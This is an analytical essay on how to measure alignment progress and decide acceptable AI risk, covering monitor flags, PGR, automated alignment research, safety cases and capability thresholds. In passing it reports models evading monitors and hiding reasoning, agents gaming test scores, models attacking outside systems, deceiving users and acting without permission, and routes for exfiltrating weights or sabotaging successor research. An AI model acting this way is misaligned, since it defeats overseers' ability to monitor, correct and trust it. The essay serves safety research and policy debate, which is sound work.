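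Fewer flags indicate better behaviour only if the monitors are still as likely to notice misbehaviour. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitors catch the old one 80 times and the new one 40 times. The number of flags has halved, although the behaviour is no better. Nothing in OpenAI's results shows that this happened. Astra also did better in other alignment tests, and most of the evidence about evasion comes from cases where testers asked models to evade monitoring. Still, using flags to measure progress requires also measuring how much of the misbehaviour the monitors catch.

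### Performance gap recovered

Audits depend on someone who can recognise bad behaviour. Leike's "hard problem" begins where people can no longer do this. Researchers can imitate that situation today by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers know. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR.

Suppose a weak model answers 60% of the questions correctly. A strong model trained on the correct answers gets 90%, so the gap between them is 30 percentage points. The researchers then train another copy of the strong model using only the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and it gets 75%. It has recovered 15 of the 30 points:

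PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%.

A PGR of 0% means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 100% means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve alignment methods on their own. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23% in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five.

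This does not mean that the problem of supervising superhuman AI is 97% solved. Researchers can calculate a PGR only for tasks with known correct answers, because the calculation uses the strong model's score after training on those answers. Nobody has correct answers for the tasks that worry Leike. A method with a high PGR on questions people can check may also work on questions they can't, but researchers can't confirm this by calculating a PGR. PGR also doesn't measure why a model gives right answers, so a model that was waiting for an opportunity to seize power could score 100%.

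Leike reports much less success with what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where it is difficult to say what a good answer is. His team spent a good part of 2025 on these tasks, made little progress, and does not fully understand why. Much of alignment research consists of such tasks. He hopes to avoid the problem by separating out parts of the research where progress can be measured, so it is important that the measures are good.

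In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this approach in August 2026 on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on small open models. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 85% on a safety test gained 45 of a possible 60 points, for a score of 75%.

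Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which penalises neglecting any one test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the 50% a simple average would give. The researchers also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in nearly all the automated audits.

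For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two figures as directly comparable. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy results overstates how well that attempt worked.

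The experiment also shows how a measure can lose its value. When agents tried to improve the score on only one test, their methods raised that score without fixing the underlying fault, so they did not carry over to other tests. Using several different tests and hiding one of them solved this problem, but a company that repeatedly chose methods by their results on the hidden test would gradually turn it into another target. In a later part of the study, agents worked on much larger models and used audits as the score to improve, so those audits could no longer serve as an independent check on the same methods.

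### Three readings of the same results

Garriga-Alonso, Leike and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find weaknesses in its alignment work, think current models are fairly well aligned, but they disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate from this.

Garriga-Alonso expects current methods to be enough. Transformer quotes him as saying that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He compares the future of alignment to a proof by induction. He argues that people already have one aligned model, and that each aligned model can help supervise a slightly more intelligent successor, so the process can continue indefinitely. He cites experiments in which people without much expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger model. He still wants Anthropic's researchers to continue because their work is succeeding, but thinks most others could do something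 else.

Leike shares much of this optimism but does not assume the methods will keep working once people cannot understand what models do. He writes that improving alignment would then be like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of alignment problems. Misbehaving models have often written down their bad reasoning where people could read it, and testers have been able to provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. A developer who can see a fault can try a fix and check whether it worked. Hubinger expects later models to be better at hiding their faults, which would take away this advantage.

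Hubinger worries most about a kind of training that has hardly begun, in which AI learns to do long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to train AI this way. Success in such tasks often depends on gaining money and influence and on not being shut down, so enough of this training might produce an AI that wants these things and pretends to be aligned to keep its goals. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20–25%. The good audit results of 2025 did little to change his mind, because the audited models had received little of it.

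He has changed his mind where the evidence was relevant. He once gave a 5–10% chance that simply training larger models to predict text would make them dangerously misaligned. Developers have since done this on a huge scale without finding such a problem, and he has lowered his estimate to 1–5%.

Hubinger's main objection to the argument from induction is that it may fail without anyone noticing. Even a misaligned model that couldn't take over the world could quietly sabotage the research meant to align its successor, for example by reversing the result of an experiment, and leave the takeover to the successor. Garriga-Alonso replies that people would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of the previous one, and that sabotage would probably leave traces in the model's reasoning or internal workings. OpenAI's findings about Astra make traces in a model's reasoning a less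 reliable safeguard than when the two men had this exchange.

A mathematical induction requires proof that every step works. The audits of 2025 and 2026 are evidence that a few early steps worked, but the break-ins are evidence that even these went less smoothly than the scores suggested. People noticed and survived the failures, as Garriga-Alonso's argument requires. But his conclusion that present methods will suffice also requires the later steps to work, and there is little evidence that they will. Hubinger's claim is easier to defend because he says only that the hard cases are untested. He thinks it quite possible that they will turn out well.

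### How much of the work is done

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, which many researchers now use. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". Engineers made the steam engine safe mostly by trial and error. Apollo needed an enormous, organised effort but relied on known physics. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. More money and staff might not help answer it, because it may require an idea that nobody has had.

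Hubinger expects developers to succeed at alignment if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect. He says alignment would then be somewhere between trivial and as hard as building the steam engine. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, but does not rule out something close to it. Audits cannot yet settle how hard alignment is, because they measure progress on easily detected faults, and alignment would be easy if those were the only ones.

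One guess from early 2026 is that alignment is about 10–20% done. It is based on comparing person-years of work, using very rough figures that came largely from chatbots. People had spent perhaps 10,000 person-years on AI safety (range 3,600 to 27,000). Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000, and Apollo, including the work leading up to it, took about 3.5 million. If 10,000 person-years is 10–20% of the work alignment needs, the total is 50,000 to 100,000, which is more than the steam engine and far less than Apollo. If alignment instead takes as much work as Apollo, only about 0.3% is done.

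So the percentage depends almost entirely on the size of a job that nobody has finished. It also depends on what people are counting:

- *A share of the labour* is what the guess of 10–20% tries to estimate.
- *A share of the risk* gives a very different answer. By Dalrymple's revised estimate of the chance of extinction, more than 80% of the risk had gone.
- *A share of the gap on known tests* can be higher still, like the 85% that Claude agents closed for deception in a small model.

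These figures do not contradict each other, but none of them shows how far away a solution is. If the easiest measures are also the most effective, a small part of the work may remove most of the risk. Removing the rest may then take most of the work.

For some problems, no one can say what percentage of the work is done until the problem is solved. By 1993 mathematicians had checked Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about all whole-number exponents greater than 2, for every exponent up to four million. Infinitely many exponents remained, so this was no definite fraction of a proof. Andrew Wiles completed a proof the following year by an entirely different method. If alignment resembles P versus NP, closing the gap on one test after another could be like checking more exponents, whereas if it resembles the steam engine, each repaired fault brings a solution closer.

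### A category that may widen

Even if alignment improves steadily, people might not notice, because they might start to count milder behaviour as misaligned. Psychologists have found a similar effect in experiments unrelated to AI.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. This share stayed the same for one group and fell to 6% for another. As blue dots became rarer, the second group started to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple, even when the researchers had warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent. Other participants widened their idea of a threatening face when such faces became rare, and of an unethical research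 proposal when most proposals were harmless. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer shades blue.

The participants were not AI researchers, and they made quick judgements one after another, without written criteria or colleagues to argue with. The study therefore does not show that alignment researchers are changing what they count as misaligned, but it does give a reason to check. If blackmail disappears from the transcripts, a researcher who reads them every day may start to see a slightly evasive answer as a serious fault. Conversely, people who see agents bend rules every day may stop regarding that behaviour as misaligned.

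A standard can also become stricter for reasons other than this effect. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, but in September it called them misalignment. It changed its description after it reran the models from points in the original transcripts and found that Mythos 5 usually kept attacking even when the evidence that its targets were real became clearer. People can also have good reason to choose a stricter standard, because a fault that was harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that runs a company's computers.

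Researchers could check whether their judgement has drifted by mixing old and new transcripts, removing the dates, and scoring them all by the same written criteria. An AI judge can do this fairly cheaply, as long as developers keep using the same one. Anthropic broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Better tests are welcome, but developers also have to run them on old models, because results from different tests reveal little about a trend.

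### Which standards the measures bear on

Audits bear most directly on Christiano's standard, that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. They provide evidence about particular models, in situations that people have thought of and can still understand. Even then, they measure what a model does, and people have to infer from that what it is trying to do.

PGR and the work on automated researchers bear on part of Carlsmith's standard, which requires that people can safely draw out a superintelligence's main beneficial capabilities. The experiments suggest that weak supervisors can get good work from stronger systems on questions with known answers. They do not show that supervisors could do the same with a superintelligence, or with a system that deliberately underperformed.

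Yudkowsky's minimum standard concerns a pivotal task, and no audit has convincingly simulated such a task. Good scores might still persuade someone that the risk of disaster is below 50%, but Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger could reach different estimates from the same scores, because their estimates would depend mostly on their views about untested cases.

The standards of near-term and permanent safety cover all the AI systems in the world, so the worst model in use matters more than the best. Leike has remarked that an evil Claude would be easy to make, and a thief could do so by retraining stolen weights. Anthropic also found worse behaviour in teams of agents, which an audit of one model at a time would miss.

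None of these measures can establish complete alignment or Leike's once-and-for-all solution. No judge model can determine what people would value after unlimited reflection, and no score is a proof. Safety at all scales also concerns systems far more powerful than any that researchers can test. Yampolskiy's standard of human control requires people to be able to explain an AI's choices and verify the explanation. The closest thing to a measure of this is how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI's evidence indicates that this got worse between Sol and Astra, while the alignment scores improved.

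## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Audit scores alone are not enough to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to take this risk into account, because evidence never makes a claim certain and they must judge when it is strong enough. In his example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

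Rudner argued that scientists must still judge whether there is enough evidence even if they only report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He reasoned that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the claim that it is 3%, and must have judged that there was enough evidence for that claim.

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that such judgements also affect the data. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, experts who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Scientists who count borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms, and those who don't will miss more real dangers. Anyone who writes instructions for an AI judge has to make the same choice about borderline transcripts.

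Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release a model, because they accept different levels of risk. The same model can also require different evidence when its use changes, for example when a company that used it to answer questions lets it run a power station. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

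### When to stop waiting

People can demand strong evidence that an AI is safe without demanding certainty. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and that each year of delay does 1 unit because people go without the benefits of AI. The risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, and safety research halves it every year. If the risk is now *r*, another year of research prevents 100 × *r*/2, or 50*r*, units of expected harm. This is more than the harm from the delay as long as *r* is above 2%. The risk falls to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%, so people should stop waiting after four years. They would not be certain that the AI was safe, but another year of delay would do more harm than the research would prevent.

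Human extinction may be much worse than 100 years of delay. If it is as bad as 100,000 years of delay, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and reaching it takes fourteen years. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse adds only ten years to the wait, because halving the risk every year for ten years cuts it about a thousandfold.

The wait is this short only because research keeps halving the risk. Suppose instead that research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, waiting would never be worthwhile, because even the first year would reduce the expected loss by only 0.2 units. If it would mean a loss of 100,000 units, people should wait about 530 years, which in practice is a permanent ban. So disagreements about how bad extinction would be matter much more when safety research is slow.

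This rule compares launching now with launching later. It doesn't show that launching is better than never building the AI. A 20% risk of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 20 units, so launching is justified only if the AI's benefits are worth more than 20 years of delay.

Nobody knows the real risk precisely, and disagreement among experts can be a reason to wait. Suppose a government thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, depending on which group of experts is right. If it gives each group even odds, the overall risk is about 5%, well above the 2% threshold. The overall risk falls below 2% only if the government gives the pessimists less than about a 19% chance of being right.

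The loss from delay also depends on who is deciding. A company may feel that it loses 10 units instead of 1 with each year of delay, because a rival could overtake it. Its threshold would then be 20%, and it would gain nothing by waiting even one year. This is a reason not to let companies set the threshold, even if they are honest about the risk.

### Bostrom's models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), offers a more detailed model, which measures the harm from delay in years of human life. In his view, humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation than a person playing Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

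He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

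These limits come from a choice between launching immediately and never launching. They are much lower if people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk, which is about 0.69 if the risk halves each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

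(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

Bostrom notes that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because the AI would either soon be safe enough or waiting would achieve little. In this model, an "acceptable" risk can therefore be a terrible one that people have no good way to reduce.

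The threshold also differs between people. If research halves the risk every year, the formula gives a threshold of about 22% for someone with five years to live and about 2.3% for someone with sixty. At a current risk of 20%, the first person should want an immediate launch, while the second should prefer to wait about three years. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to have reason to want superintelligence sooner, and adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best wait for society as a whole.

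Bostrom's most important assumption is that only people already alive count. Most earlier models, as he says, took future generations into account. Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future, and without superintelligence there is a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes. If research halves the risk from AI every year, the threshold drops from 3.4% to about 0.14%, and with a starting risk of 20%, the wait is about seven years. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the wait is about 80 years, whereas under Bostrom's formula it is best to launch immediately.

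Bostrom writes in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an all-things-considered judgement about the best date would have to include factors he left out. In the online discussion, one reader objected that societies should not base decisions on this view at all. The reply was that real governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to foreigners, let alone people who may live thousands of years from now. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that governments are right to do so.

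In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's model would probably give him a higher threshold for acceptable risk than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

In economic models, the acceptable level of risk also depends on how much people value extra wealth. Chad Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) models a society that decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If people gain little from becoming richer, they should stop much sooner, but they should tolerate far more risk if the AI also extends their lives. Houlden extends the model to include other sources of growth and the option to pause for safety work, and finds that the other sources of growth weaken the case for accepting high levels of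 risk.

### Waiting for evidence

In a later version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Someone would have to be willing to stop just when going ahead is most tempting. The leading developer can pause alone only until its rivals catch up, and Bostrom thinks leads are currently just a few months.

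He also considers what developers should do if they don't know how dangerous their system is. The developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They then run occasional safety tests, and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each one. Their best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

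This comes close to what a justified announcement would require. Developers would say in advance which results would persuade them the risk was low enough, without claiming it was zero. But the tests in the model are very informative. If the seven risks stayed fixed, a single pass would cut the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems almost always fail. Bostrom's policy therefore depends on dangerous systems not recognising the tests, or on other evidence that those systems cannot fake.

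### Thresholds and estimates

People arguing about AI risk quote two kinds of percentages that are easy to confuse. A threshold is the highest risk someone would accept, while an estimate is the risk they think exists. Yudkowsky's 50% is not quite either, since he uses it to mark success at alignment, not to recommend taking such a gamble.

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell proposes a threshold for extinction risk. He takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction would be worse, so he puts its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

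Those multiples imply a current risk of about one in a thousand per year. The same interview gives much higher estimates from technology executives: 25% from Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. If Amodei's 25% were spread over ten years, AI would have to become between 2.5 million and 25 million times safer to meet Russell's threshold. In December 2025, according to Transformer, Russell said that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer", so the improvement he calls for depends on which risk estimate he starts from.

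The nuclear figure is also unsettled. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports it as one in a million. For existing plants, American regulators have used a looser benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years of operation. The world's power reactors have had several meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Russell's figure is therefore better understood as a goal than as the risk people have actually lived with.

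There is also no agreed way to derive an acceptable risk of extinction from the acceptable risk of a meltdown. Russell sets the acceptable chance of extinction ten to a hundred times lower. If it fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be far lower still, because extinction would kill about two million times as many people as an accident with 4,000 deaths. According to NDTV, Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, which would at least leave the choice to people whom voters can remove.

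Dalrymple estimated a 5–8% chance of extinction, but did not offer that as an acceptable risk. Transformer points out that a one-in-20 chance could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces, greater than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety, according to Transformer. His figure is similar to Dalrymple's, but Dalrymple assumes no more progress on alignment. Greenblatt also thinks the risk would probably be lower than 7% if the whole world tried very hard.

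Even people who agreed on an estimate of the risk could reach very different decisions. Suppose that the risk is 5% and halves every year. By Bostrom's formula, people should wait about seven months. If Russell's upper limit of one in 100 million applied to the launch, they should wait about 22 years, so even a limit this strict wouldn't rule out a launch.

Showing that the risk had fallen that far would be much harder than waiting. Nuclear engineers establish a risk of one in ten million per year by combining evidence about separate parts, since they can't run a reactor for ten million years. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and two independent safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, the chance of an accident is one in ten million per year. The calculation works only if the safeguards are independent, and a misaligned AI, unlike a broken pump, might look for a way to defeat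 both at once.

### Who should have to prove what

Koch reports that Russell thinks developers should have to prove their systems are safe. Developers choose to create the risk and expect to profit from it, but they share the danger with billions of people who never agreed to it. Developers also have the weights, the training records and the results of internal tests, so outsiders could hardly produce the evidence without their help. Many countries already make drug companies provide evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

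The lack of consent also weakens Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life. A company that launches a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would rather wait until it is safer.

A company that accepted this burden alone might lose its place to a less careful one. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell told an audience he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, governments would have to impose the burden on every developer.

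People who want to halt development also ask others to bear a cost. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence would not save all of them on the day of its launch, but if it would greatly speed up medicine, a long delay would cost many lives. He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Development might move to secret projects, or to less careful companies and countries.
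- An exemption for national security might shift work to the military.
- Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI when it ended.
- Governments might build a powerful system of surveillance to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and its supporters should explain how they would avoid such problems. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. Critics who want specific evidence before worrying about a hostile AI should also want it before worrying that a pause will turn into tyranny.

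Deciding who bears the burden of proof doesn't settle how strong the proof must be. Courts convict people of crimes only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, but decide most civil cases on which side is more likely to be right. The criminal standard is stricter because convicting an innocent person is an especially serious mistake, which is Rudner's point applied to law. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to launch a superintelligence should need much stronger evidence than someone who wants a six-month pause, because extinction, unlike a pause, is permanent. A worldwide ban lasting decades would need more support than a short pause, since people who died during the ban could not benefit from its end.

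When the evidence is inconclusive, the best default depends on what researchers could do with more time. If a year of testing could show whether a system is dangerous, launching it now would mean deciding without valuable information. If researchers have run out of useful tests and ideas, delay is harder to defend as a way of making that system safer, and supporters of delay have to argue instead that nobody should build it.

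### The precautionary principle

A strict precautionary principle forbids any action that could cause a catastrophe until someone has shown that it will not. This rules out launching a superintelligence, but it also rules out delaying one, because delay could cause a catastrophe too and nobody can prove that it will not. A superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would otherwise happen, and enforcing a ban might itself start a war. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection to strict precaution in other areas.

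Milder versions avoid this problem. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. People can then act on incomplete evidence, but they still have to compare the costs and benefits.

People can support a halt without accepting the strict version of the precautionary principle. Soares, for example, wants a worldwide halt but has dismissed the principle as nonsense if it means never taking risks even when the benefits clearly outweigh them.

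Launching a superintelligence and waiting both carry some risk, as the objection to strict precaution shows, but the risks need not be equal. Suppose that launching today has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that a year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of extinction from some other cause. Waiting a year gives humanity a better chance of survival if research in that time reduces the risk of the launch by even a tenth of a percentage point. If research has stalled completely, waiting another year only adds to the danger, unless people are prepared never to launch.

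## Completion tests that have been proposed, and who would accept them

People who decide to wait for safer AI need a way to tell when to stop waiting. Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed several tests, though few were meant to define when alignment is "solved". A useful test must be possible both to pass and to fail, and someone has to decide the result. It also matters whether a pass covers only the system tested or the next, more capable one as well.

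### Safety cases

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company wants its programmers to use a new AI agent for 90 days, and claims that the agent will not copy its own weights to an outside computer. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the company's network lets only 10 gigabytes out per day. The company argues that copying the weights out would take 200 days even if the agent used the entire daily limit. The evidence is the size of the file, the network's settings, and a report by engineers who tried to get more data out and failed.

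A reviewer can then look for gaps. If the agent compressed the weights to half their size, it would still need 100 days, so the argument still holds. But the agent might persuade an employee to carry a disk out of the building, which the argument doesn't cover. The company would have to add evidence about who can reach the machines, or limit its claim to copying over the network.

The safety case in this example doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so the company could make the same case for an AI it believed to be hostile. A convincing safety case is therefore not always evidence of alignment. As AI gets better at getting around barriers, the case for using it has to rely more on evidence about its motives, which is much weaker.

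Safety cases don't require certainty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves people to decide how much risk they accept. In its own sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of an AI's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a case would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to one system in a given context, so a new model needs a new case, or at least a revised one.

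In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper says this documentation should ideally amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

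The documentation would cover how the company trains, contains and monitors a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the details. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. They would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. They would also use models from the training run itself to attack its containment systems.

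*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains who would decide whether a training run can proceed under OpenAI's safety guidelines. Another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

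A developer could meet these requirements, and several people have the power to fail a developer that doesn't. But safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft with a safety case, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company could easily make the same mistake after releasing several models without disaster.

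Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money and time whenever they use it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees complained to executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the company's agents attacked outside systems. The executives ignored them to meet release deadlines. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Other companies have also relied mainly on their own judgement. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, in 2025 Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and a trust, while Google DeepMind relied on its own safety councils.

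OpenAI has since let in some outsiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such subversion.
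- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it, because clean tests and a clean record would be much less reassuring if models could hide their reasoning. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may remove confidential details but not findings it merely dislikes. Mowshowitz welcomes this, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

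Mowshowitz also doubts that OpenAI's list of safeguards is enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (posted as thezvi), he says that following all of it would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about relying on lists of risks. In the example above, the company thought about the network but forgot the employee with the disk, and a superintelligence would be much better than the company at finding such omissions.

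The September guidelines cover training, not deployment. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. At least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, has failed OpenAI's checks. The company abandoned its release after tests found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train new models from the same base, so it did not lose its whole investment.

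### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a test for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can monitor the model reliably, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

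They would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

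Perplexity has weaknesses as a shared measure. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology publication InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. A company could therefore pass a threshold without anyone else knowing.

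Nobody can fail this test yet, because OpenAI gives no figure for the first threshold and does not say how reliable monitoring must be. It also does not say who would enforce the limits. But the proposal covers future systems, since each further threshold requires a new demonstration.

Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would let these limits rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and people become more capable. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the most powerful AI possible.

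### Handing the work to AI

Leike's plan depends on a handoff to a trusted AI alignment researcher. *Alignment is not solved* gives two reasons for thinking that building one is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Human researchers could understand the work of an AI at their own level, because it would be working in their field. And if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher could too.

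Checking whether an AI is good enough at alignment research is fairly easy. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code at Anthropic, and models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. But this only shows that Claude is useful. Leike says the AI must also be "sufficiently aligned", but gives no threshold for that.

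Greenblatt considers a more complete handoff in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. AIs would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other dangers and making strategic decisions. He thinks they would have to meet several conditions:

- They are not scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They faithfully pursue people's interests even on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check.
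- They have the skill and judgement to do such work well when they get little or no feedback.
- They remain open to correction by some group of humans, who keep control of long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth.

He would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones would be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Even AIs no smarter than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast, which would let one of them do two and a half years of work in a month.

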